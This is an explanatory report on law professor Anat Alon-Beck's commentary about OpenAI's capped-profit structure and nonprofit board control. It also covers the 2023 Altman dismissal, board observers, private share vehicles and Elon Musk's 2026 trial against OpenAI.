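# Anat Alon-Beck on nonprofit control and capped profits at mission-driven AI labs

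## OpenAI's capped-profit structure and Alon-Beck's writing on it

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with a mission to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. From 2019 to 2025 it ran its business through a capped-profit company, a for-profit company in which investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment and any further profit would go to a nonprofit parent. The parent's board had nonprofit control, the legal power to govern the for-profit company, chiefly by choosing and removing the people who ran it. OpenAI hoped this structure would let it raise money on the scale of a large technology company without giving investors control of its decisions.

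Anat Alon-Beck, a professor of law at Case Western Reserve University and a visiting scholar at Harvard Law School, has commented on the arrangement since 2023. She studies "unicorns", startups worth more than $1 billion before they sell shares to the public. *Mythical Unicorns and How to Find Them* (Alon-Beck and Livingstone, 2022) covers how much these companies disclose, and *Dual fiduciaries* (Alon-Beck, 2023) covers the duties of the people who run them. OpenAI is a unicorn worth many times $1 billion, with powerful corporate investors and few disclosure obligations, but unlike the others, it has a charity at the top of its corporate structure.

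### The texts

Alon-Beck's direct argument about capped profits takes up a few paragraphs of *Musk's OpenAI and Warren Clashes to Steer AI Governance's Future*, a Bloomberg Law opinion article of 27 December 2024 that she wrote with Seth Oranburg, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire. They briefly describe the model, in which investors could earn up to 100 times their money and the remaining profits went to the parent. They ask whether OpenAI can serve both its mission and its investors, and note that the law offers no conventional form for a hybrid entity, an organisation built to pursue both a public purpose and private returns. They also allow that capped-profit models might someday become a standard form.

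Her other comments on OpenAI, and her work on neighbouring subjects, are scattered over three years:

- December 2023: an interview with Yahoo Finance on the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck examines OpenAI drama* (2023) summarises in a sentence. She also spoke to the Financial Times about a sale of OpenAI shares after the crisis. Case Western Reserve University's *Share sale set to test financial impact of OpenAI's leadership turmoil* has her remark that the episode "hurt their valuation".
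- March 2024: an interview on Elon Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI*.
- May 2024: a post with Nizan Geslevich Packin, a law professor at Baruch College, on investors' representatives who attend board meetings without a vote, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?*. The scholarly version is Packin and Alon-Beck (2025), in *Board Observers*, and Packin and Alon-Beck (2026) returned to influence without formal control in the NYU Journal of Law & Business.
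- October and November 2024: interviews on OpenAI's plan to restructure. The sources are Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck and Eric Chaffee discuss OpenAI's plans to restructure* (2024) and Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discusses OpenAI and transparency* (2024).
- May 2026: a post of her own on the private market in AI shares, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles*.
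- May and June 2026: interviews on the Musk trial, with summaries in Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discusses Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI* (2026) and Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discusses OpenAI trial* (2026).

The university's summaries are a few sentences long at most. They give her topics and some of her conclusions, with little of the reasoning.

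### Whom directors serve

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors to act loyally and carefully for the purpose or persons they serve. In an ordinary startup, those persons are the stockholders. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, observe that venture investors often hold most of the votes and board seats of their own, so directors who displease them may not stay long. Stockholders can also sue. But Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, points out that even on a strict reading of Delaware law, directors may spend money and time on safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term shareholder value, and courts rarely second-guess them.

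A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to the organisation's purpose, so a director who turns down a lucrative deal to protect that purpose is doing the job properly and doesn't have to justify the decision by long-run returns. But without shareholders, a nonprofit also lacks the people most likely to complain. According to ProMarket's *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit?* (2024), typically only fellow fiduciaries and the state attorney general have standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to sue a nonprofit's directors for failing in their duties, so a large donor typically cannot.

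OpenAI tried to apply nonprofit-style duties to a profit-making business. On its website, which Fan and Nguyen quote, OpenAI named humanity as the nonprofit's principal beneficiary, ahead of OpenAI's investors, and said the for-profit subsidiary was subject to the same mission. The subsidiary's legal form let OpenAI write these priorities into a contract. It was first a limited partnership and later a limited liability company (LLC), and Weiss explains that an LLC's founding agreement can easily modify or even eliminate the managers' fiduciary duties.

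### How the structure worked

OpenAI changed its structure in 2019 because it needed more money. Its founders and backers had pledged $1 billion in 2015, but by OpenAI's own account only about $130 million arrived, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. In its announcement of the new structure, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no legal structure that balanced raising capital with serving the mission. Unlike a nonprofit, a subsidiary could offer its funders a return and its engineers equity.

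The original charity, OpenAI, Inc., sat at the top of the new structure. In March 2019 its board had three employees (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and five outsiders. The Economist reported that under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of directors could add or remove directors, and investors had no seat. Weiss cautions that it is unclear how far those bylaws stayed in force during the capped-profit years.

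TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that the charity wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business. That business was originally OpenAI LP, which employed most of OpenAI's roughly 100 staff. Investors and employees were its limited partners, with a claim on profits but no power to manage. By August 2024 the operating company was OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft, the largest investor, appears to have held its economic rights there directly, while the charity, the employees and the other investors held theirs through a holding company. These changes left the charity in control. A majority of its board could still replace the people who ran the business, as four of its six directors did when they dismissed Altman in November 2023.

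OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without such stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay investors or employees. In the Bloomberg Law article, Alon-Beck and Oranburg warn that directors who benefit financially from the for-profit side are in a biased position when they decide about the mission. The rules addressed this concern for ownership stakes but did less to limit the influence of salaries and careers, and three of the eight directors worked for the subsidiary.

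Everyone who invested in OpenAI LP or worked for it signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. According to The Economist, the company also reserved the right to reinvest all its profits until it had created artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The board would decide when that had happened, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI. Investors had therefore signed terms that allowed the board to shelve a profitable product for safety's sake.

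### Who was to receive the profits

OpenAI announced that investors and employees would receive returns first, up to their caps, and that the nonprofit would own everything beyond. The rest of the payment order is known only from secondary accounts, which agree that the nonprofit came last. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a market-research page, puts the earliest investors and employees first and Microsoft after them. According to the technology commentator M.G. Siegler, Microsoft's share of profits was 75% at first and 49% later. Fan and Nguyen describe it as up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until Microsoft had recovered a certain part of its investment.

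An investor who puts in an amount *I* under a cap of *m* times receives either *V*, the profit attributable to that stake, or *m* × *I*, whichever is smaller. The nonprofit receives the rest. For example, a $10 million investment in the first round, under the 100-times cap, can return at most $1 billion. If $1.5 billion is attributable to the stake, the investor gets $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $500 million. If $900 million is attributable to it, the investor gets all of it.

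OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it expected the cap to fall in future rounds as the risks shrank, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that July, was not part of the 100-times round. The actual figures remained private, but Weiss cites a press rumour that Microsoft's 2019 investment was capped at 20 times, which would have let it collect $20 billion. The 100-times figure in the Bloomberg Law article is therefore accurate for the first investors but too high to apply to all investors.

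The Economist reported in November 2023 that, after a rule change, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Neither the 2019 announcement nor Weiss's description of the structure mentions such an increase, so The Economist is the only source for it here. If the report was right and the increases compounded, the cap would have doubled in a little under four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The table applies several caps to the same $10 million stake, with $1.5 billion attributable to it.

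| Cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times (the rumour about Microsoft) | $200 million | $1.3 billion |
| 100 times (first round) | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 144 times (100 times after two rises of 20%) | $1.44 billion | $60 million |
| 207 times (after four rises) | $1.5 billion | nothing |

A profit cap that rises by 20% a year leaves something for the nonprofit only if profits outgrow the cap. This question became moot early, in October 2025, when OpenAI moved all its equity holders to ordinary stock that shares proportionally in any growth, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

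Even a steady cap of 100 times probably did little to restrain anyone. First-round investors would keep every extra dollar, as they would in an ordinary startup, until their stake had returned a hundredfold. When OpenAI announced the structure, TechCrunch noted the complaint that it was "limited" in name only and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have served many of the same goals.

Weiss also argues that caps often fail to constrain the investors who matter most. Large technology companies tend to invest in AI startups for strategic reasons, such as early access to technology or new customers for their own products, and a cap on profits does not limit those gains. Weiss cites an earlier article by Alon-Beck, among others, on the motives of these corporate investors. Microsoft is an example. Fan and Nguyen report that a significant part of its funding for OpenAI came as cloud computing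 purchases instead of cash. Weiss adds that capped investors have less to gain from patience, so they may resist spending on safety that pays off only later. That effect should be weak while an investor still has a hundredfold return to come and grow stronger as the investor nears the cap.

If the cap was a loose restraint, limiting the company depended mostly on the board. The board's legal position was strong. It could forgo profits, withhold payouts and dismiss the chief executive, and investors had signed away most grounds for complaint. But no contract obliged them to fund the next round. Microsoft's commitment grew from $1 billion in 2019 to more than $13 billion. In October 2024 OpenAI raised a further $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and Fan and Nguyen report that this money was contingent on a change in the governance structure. This raises the question of whether a nonprofit's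 board can discipline a subsidiary that needs ever more outside money.

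## Whether one board can serve a mission and investors

Alon-Beck and Oranburg doubt that OpenAI can serve "two masters", its mission and its investors. Their reasons appear in several short passages of the Bloomberg Law article, which amount to this argument:

1. A company with both a mission and investors will sometimes have to choose between them.
2. No one has worked out how to run such a company in practice.
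3. One goal often consumes the other.
4. Directors with a financial interest in the business are biased judges of the mission.
5. Hybrid entities therefore need strong, independent boards to keep the mission first, and they need to be open about their goals and structure.

The fairest reading of Alon-Beck and Oranburg is that hybrids usually fail under existing boards and laws. They write only that one goal "often" consumes the other, and they also ask lawmakers for new rules. But if nobody has made a dual purpose work, it is unclear why a better board would succeed.

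OpenAI denied that its structure forced a choice between its mission and its investors. In a court filing of 13 December 2024, in Elon Musk's lawsuit, it argued that the capped-profit model let it compete with other technology companies while staying true to its mission. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that when the case went to trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyers played recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, a former director, and Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, to show that OpenAI's leaders had believed massive outside investment was necessary. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), another OpenAI lawyer said the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford.

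This reply addresses money better than priorities. A nonprofit with $200 billion can pay for a great deal of good work, but Alon-Beck and Oranburg ask what happens when the mission and the business need different things. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on products while she worked there. In late 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI. Campbell said it would be difficult to achieve the mission without such work. This is one former employee's view, but it describes the kind of change that worries Alon-Beck and Oranburg.

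OpenAI also soon stopped defending the cap. On 27 December 2024, two weeks after the filing and on the day the Bloomberg Law article appeared, it published its case for a new structure. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, OpenAI argued that donations and capped profits could not cover the enormous cost of developing AGI. The two positions are compatible if the cap worked at OpenAI's 2019 scale but no longer did by 2024. But then the structure could balance mission and investors only while OpenAI needed relatively little money from investors.

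### Companies that charities already control

The claim that no one has made a dual purpose work is too broad. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s New Corporate Structure Sets Up a Tangled Legal Future, Experts Say*, Angeli Patel, director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Business, points to two older examples: the chocolate maker Hershey, whose majority shareholder is a trust, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm. Digital Planet adds the clothing company Patagonia, whose founding family transferred its ownership to a nonprofit trust, and BRAC, a development organisation founded in Bangladesh that controls several businesses serving the poor.

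Foundation-owned companies are more common in Europe than in the United States. *Amoral Drift* summarises research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, who found that these companies are relatively profitable. They appear to do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners but keep some distance from the managers. Scholars still disagree about how durable the structure is.

A charity can therefore control a successful company for a long time. But the charity behind Hershey has an easier task than OpenAI's board. The Hershey trust supports a school for children from low-income families, so a more profitable chocolate company means more money for the school. Patagonia's profits also fund environmental causes. In both cases the charity mostly wants what an ordinary shareholder wants, so its mission rarely conflicts with profit. OpenAI's mission concerns the product itself,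 so its board may have to delay or shelve a profitable model. Mozilla is a closer comparison, because its browser is meant to serve a public purpose.

Hershey and Mozilla also need far less outside capital than OpenAI. Altman wrote in May 2025 that AI would require hundreds of billions of dollars and eventually trillions, while Hershey and Mozilla have mostly lived on what their businesses earn. A company in that position can disappoint investors and still pay its staff, whereas OpenAI has had to return to investors every year or two. The examples disprove the claim that nobody has combined a mission with a business, but nobody had shown that a charity could keep control of a company that needed outside money on this scale.

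### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Alon-Beck and Oranburg's remedy, a strong and independent board, had already been tried in November 2023, when four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders with no equity in OpenAI, who therefore did not have the financial bias that Alon-Beck and Oranburg warn about.

At the time, the directors said publicly only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Testimony at the 2026 trial supplied much of the rest. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it and worried about his resistance to oversight. According to RTÉ, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati described Altman telling different people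 opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities. If the directors believed what they later said under oath, they were doing that job.

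Most of the company threatened to quit, as Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) recounts, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. According to *Amoral Drift*, Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees and played a central role in the negotiations. Outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering writing their own stakes down to zero. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board, and he rejoined it in March 2024.

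The directors kept their legal powers throughout those days, but if they had insisted on using them, they might have been left in charge of a company with few employees. They also depended on Microsoft's servers, and Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that losing them would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. The directors' independence meant they had no personal reason to favour investors, but it didn't give them any bargaining power. To win, they would have needed cash in reserve, another supplier of computing power, or enough staff on their side.

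Openness might have helped the directors with the staff, whom they asked to accept the loss of a popular chief executive with almost no explanation. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, phoning employees to describe an "evil coup". A detailed public account from the directors might not have changed the result, but it would have given employees a second version of events. The episode supports Alon-Beck and Oranburg's call for transparency more than their call for independence.

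In *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Toby Ord reasons that if the board was powerless to affect OpenAI's behaviour, it was probably good to expose that. Charles Elson, an experienced company director whom OODA Loop quotes, thought that a for-profit and a nonprofit "don't mix". A popular proposal at the time was to dissolve the nonprofit, which would have ended the conflict but left OpenAI answerable only to investors.

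Alon-Beck's published comments from those weeks are brief. The Case Western Reserve University summary of her Yahoo Finance interview gives none of her conclusions. In the Financial Times, after remarking on the damage to OpenAI's valuation, she predicted that the valuation would not rise unless the company took "the proper measures". Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck examines report highlighting financial impact of OpenAI* (2023) does not specify those measures. The planned sale of employees' shares closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Any damage was therefore modest or short-lived, although the new board may have been one of the measures she meant.

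### Employees and suppliers with a stake

*Amoral Drift* explains more fully why the board gave way. The term comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies abandon social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to drop a costly commitment, such as avoiding pollution. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Managers can foresee this, so they drop the commitment themselves to keep control of the company.

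OpenAI had no scattered shareholders of this kind, and its investors could not vote directors out. The chapter argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders," the employees and suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. Startups offer these stakes because they rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce talent and computing power. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, acknowledged at the trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million.

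Alon-Beck and Oranburg want to keep financial interests away from the directors. If *Amoral Drift* is right, employees and suppliers with large financial stakes can still defeat a board whose members have none. The chapter also suggests that the nonprofit's distance from the business left its directors unable to judge how the staff and Microsoft would react.

The chapter presents this as speculation, and it infers the employees' motives largely from the value of their shares. Employees could have made the same threat to resign out of loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision, or a sincere belief that the mission was safer with him in charge. Their motive matters a great deal for the choice of remedy, though it made little difference to the directors in November 2023, because the staff could leave in any case.

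If money was the motive, a company could change how it pays people. *Amoral Drift* considers share awards that grow when the company meets safety goals and shrink after accidents. Someone would have to measure safety, and the chapter favors an outside referee because a board that has itself drifted would be a poor choice. Timing is harder to fix because such awards usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. The chapter also considers bonds that the company would not have to repay if it met its social goals. The company could use the proceeds to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares, but few investors would want to buy such bonds. Neither idea would have saved the board if the motive was loyalty.

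Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have the opposite worry. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises their objection that directors whom investors did not elect can override those investors for the sake of a mission. OpenAI's directors had that power on paper, but their attempt to use it in November 2023 failed. This suggests that investors in a company so dependent on them have more protection than the documents imply.

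### Influence without a vote

On 29 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on its new board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft ‘Non-Voting Observer’ Status*. A board observer, usually chosen by an investor, attends meetings without a vote and generally without a director's fiduciary duties. Alon-Beck and Packin explain why an investor might want this instead of a full seat.

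Observers can listen to the board's discussions, ask questions and offer advice. Packin and Alon-Beck note in *The Board Whisperers* that they also see the papers directors work from. A contract with the company sets the terms. Through an observer, an investor learns how the company is doing and can press its views at board meetings, while the observer avoids most of a director's legal exposure. A US appeals court held in *Obasi* that observers do not carry the same liabilities as directors under securities law. Under English law, however, an observer whose instructions the directors habitually follow may count as a "shadow director" and owe many of a director's duties.

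Regulation gives investors further reasons to use board observers instead of voting seats. A voting seat can raise antitrust problems when an investor competes with the company, and it can draw scrutiny from the committee that reviews foreign investments for risks to US national security. Funds that manage pension money can use observers to limit their duties under pension law.

Packin and Alon-Beck's *Board Observers* reports that 82% of venture investors use board observers, including every firm with more than $500 million under management. The figures come from a survey of chief financial officers that the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body, ran for the fourth quarter of 2023. The article's abstract and two blog posts by Packin and Alon-Beck give the percentage but not the number of firms that answered. The 82% counts any firm that uses observers at all, so it does not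 show how many startups have one or how often an observer changes a decision. *The Board Whisperers* describes $500 million as the survey's lowest size bracket, but this seems inconsistent with the overall figure, which would be 100% if every respondent were that large.

In their CLS Blue Sky Blog post of May 2024, Packin and Alon-Beck use Microsoft to illustrate the appeal and risk of board observers. An observer seat on OpenAI's board gave Microsoft a view of the company's governance without the antitrust problems of a directorship. But the observer could tell Microsoft what the board discussed. Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier and largest investor, and it had since become a potential rival by hiring Mustafa Suleyman and his team from Inflection, one of OpenAI's competitors. Packin and Alon-Beck do not claim that Microsoft misused anything it learned.

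The danger posed by a board observer depended largely on a private contract. *The Board Observer* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) explains that a Delaware director's duty of loyalty generally requires confidentiality, whereas an observer has to keep secrets only if the contract says so. Directors may also speak less freely in front of a powerful investor. In *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s* (Meyer, 2024), a retired chair of a public company doubts that a board could talk candidly while customers or large shareholders were in the room.

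Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. It told OpenAI that the role had provided insight without compromising the board's independence, and that Microsoft was now confident in the company's direction. Regulators in the European Union, Britain and the United States were examining such partnerships at the time. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors.

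Microsoft's observer seat probably made little difference to who controlled OpenAI. Microsoft had no observer when it helped bring Altman back, and giving up the seat did not affect its investment or the servers it supplied. *Board Observers* is more useful for its general point that investors can guide a company without formal control. Investors can therefore influence a nonprofit board's decisions even when they have no vote.

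### Public-scale money without public disclosure

The other half of Alon-Beck and Oranburg's remedy is openness, which Alon-Beck returned to in a May 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. She argues that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, benefited from funding on the scale of a public company's without accepting a public company's duty to disclose.

The method relies on special purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold a particular investment. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a private company to start publishing information once it has enough shareholders. But it counts only "holders of record", the names on the company's books. If 1,000 people buy into a vehicle that owns OpenAI shares, the vehicle appears on OpenAI's books as one holder. Alon-Beck writes that this was "not an accidental byproduct" and that companies, funds and regulators knew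 about it.

Alon-Beck was responding to two announcements made on 11 May 2026. OpenAI warned that unauthorised transfers of its equity, including transfers through such vehicles, might be invalid. Anthropic said it would treat transactions without its board's approval as void. Alon-Beck reads the announcements as a clean-up before the companies sold shares to the public, and as a near-admission that they had tolerated the practice while it was useful. The timing fits her reading, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the vehicles had multiplied beyond the companies' control. Her post gives no estimate of how much of the money reached the companies. When a vehicle buys existing shares, the cash goes to the employee or investor who sells them.

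The post does not discuss nonprofit control, so any link to it is an inference. The most plausible link is that if OpenAI does not have to publish its accounts and major contracts, outsiders will find it harder to tell when investors' interests are gaining priority over the mission, and the nonprofit's directors will face fewer informed questions. The vehicles are less likely to have put direct pressure on the board, since people who bought through them often had no clear shareholder rights.

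Part of the disclosure gap has since closed, because Anthropic went public in November 2026 and now has to report to the public regularly. Its offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its own listing documents in June but had not decided when to go ahead. A listing also brings in new investors. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, describes Anthropic as now facing pressure from shareholders to make profits from a technology that its own leaders consider dangerous. If OpenAI follows, its nonprofit's directors will work under closer public scrutiny, but their decisions could also disappoint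 many more investors.

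## Who can enforce a safety mission

When a nonprofit's board gives way to staff and investors, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, or neglects its mission, someone else may have to go to court to enforce that mission. A court can enforce a written mission only if the people in charge have a legal duty to follow it and someone with standing is willing to sue when they don't.

OpenAI has had a written mission since 2015, but the wording is loose. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, quotes the nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation. The nonprofit's specific purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it "may also" support efforts to develop the technology safely. This wording requires safety only to the extent that unsafe AI would fail to benefit humanity. A director who wanted to release a risky model could argue that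 people would gain from having it sooner. In a 2024 article, Anupam Chander of Georgetown University and Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn Law School found OpenAI's promise of openness just as vague, since the 2015 certificate committed it only to "seek to open source technology" when applicable.

The duty to follow a mission depends on a company's legal form. Until October 2025, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company put the mission ahead of profit, and the nonprofit managed that company directly. OpenAI planned to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of those it affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by critics of the plan, including Whitmer and a former OpenAI employee, warned that the PBC could have the same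 mission as the nonprofit without having to put it first. Letting the nonprofit choose the PBC's directors would not help much, because directors owe the same duties whoever elects them. The attorneys general would also lose power, because their authority covers the nonprofit's board and they could not make the company follow the mission if that board could not.

### The possible enforcers

A nonprofit's directors can sue a colleague who breaks a fiduciary duty, or they can use their votes, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. A lawsuit by an OpenAI director would now be awkward, because nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they would be complaining about. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the only exception in September 2026 was Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee.

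State attorneys general are in the strongest position to enforce a safety mission. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits formed there, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those formed elsewhere. But both offices have little money for enforcement. In 2024 Brakman Reiser doubted that any attorney general would accept the cost and political trouble of suing OpenAI's leaders. Both offices later reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and won changes to it. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, a report from New York University's Grunin Center, attributes this scrutiny partly to OpenAI's size and visibility. Smaller companies that drift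 from their missions may escape it.

Donors usually cannot sue. Once they have made a gift, the money is no longer theirs, and unless the terms of the gift say otherwise, they must leave enforcement to the directors and the attorney general. Even a donor who has reserved a right to sue over a gift cannot use it to challenge whether the charity is following its mission as a whole. Brakman Reiser explains that these limits protect charities. If any donor could sue, opponents could drain a controversial charity with nuisance suits, and competitors could use the courts to extract value from it. Elon Musk was a large donor to OpenAI, so he is the kind of person these limits usually bar from suing, and by 2024 he was also the kind of competitor they are meant to guard against.

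Members of the public have no general right to sue over a charity's mission, even one meant to benefit all of them. They can petition an attorney general, who can ignore them. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that public pressure had helped the attorneys general stand up to a well-funded opponent. He was assessing his own campaign, but OpenAI did retreat from its original plan.

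### Musk's lawsuits

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in early 2024, alleging breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Alon-Beck told VentureBeat she was not surprised. She said Musk had the right to sue, but as the founder of a rival, xAI, he had clear "incentives to sabotage" OpenAI, and she expected any judge to recognize that. She also thought Delaware law should govern the dispute, because OpenAI had formed all its entities there. She thought Musk, who was unhappy with earlier Delaware rulings against him, might be hoping for a better result in California. A conflict between the two states, she thought, could take the case to the Supreme Court.

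In that article, the criticism of Musk's contract claim comes from a different lawyer, James Denaro of the firm CipherLaw. He doubted that the founders' general understanding was definite enough to enforce and called the suit "probably a stretch". But he saw a strong policy argument against letting startups collect pre-tax donations as charities and then move the technology into a business.

Musk filed a new suit in federal court in August 2024. By December it combined claims under antitrust, charitable trust and agency law with claims of fraud and racketeering. In Bloomberg Law, Alon-Beck and Oranburg say the claims were so mixed because no law specifically addresses a structure like OpenAI's. They report OpenAI's objection that Musk lacked standing, and they say he made no contract claim even though he cited Altman's promises. This last point is doubtful, because the Grunin Center reports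 that the judge dismissed a contract claim in 2025. Either Alon-Beck and Oranburg overlooked that claim or Musk added it later.

The case went to trial despite OpenAI's objection about standing. Daily Journal's *Judge allows Elon Musk's fraud suit against OpenAI to proceed* (2026) reported in January that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to rule for OpenAI without a trial. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial began in April, leaving a charitable trust claim (that assets given for a charitable purpose were used for something else), an unjust enrichment claim, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach of trust. Local News Matters suggested that the fraud claims would have let OpenAI argue that someone with Musk's experience was hard to fool, whereas a charitable trust claim focused attention on OpenAI's conduct. Musk got furthest with a conventional claim from charity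 law, although Alon-Beck and Oranburg are right that nobody wrote the law with hybrids in mind.

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. His lawyers argued that he gave it for a specific purpose, citing 2015 messages in which he told Altman that governance was "critical" and Altman proposed a "pure play" nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the gifts were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). They also said that OpenAI had spent the money years earlier and, as Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* reports, "exactly as intended". Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Greg Brockman, and order OpenAI to honour its original commitments. He also sought $150 billion in damages, all for charity, according to Fortune (2026).

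On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, report that the jury found Musk knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed. The American Bazaar lists later cut-off dates for the other two counts, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. Musk said he realised what was happening only in late 2022, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. The judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she would issue a brief written ruling. Musk said he would appeal to the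 Ninth Circuit.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's mission was enforceable. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they did not have to decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". Time limits do have a purpose, since OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019 and many people had invested in it by the time he sued. But they make it hard to challenge a company that changes in stages, because a donor who sues at the first stage may have little harm to point to, and the deadline may have passed by the time the harm is obvious.

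Even a win for Musk might have settled little about safety. Law360 reports that Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety and told them that a trial about AI damaging humanity "is not this trial". She also noticed the conflict of interest that Alon-Beck had pointed out two years earlier, and called it ironic that Musk was building his own for-profit AI company. But Musk's motives did not keep him from a trial and were not why he lost.

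This report relies solely on summaries from Alon-Beck's university, Case Western Reserve University, for her comments on the trial. According to one, she described each side's case to The Dispatch in May 2026, including OpenAI's reply that Musk had also pushed for control. The summary of her June radio interview lists her topics, including corporate accountability and future AI regulation, but not her conclusions.

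### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

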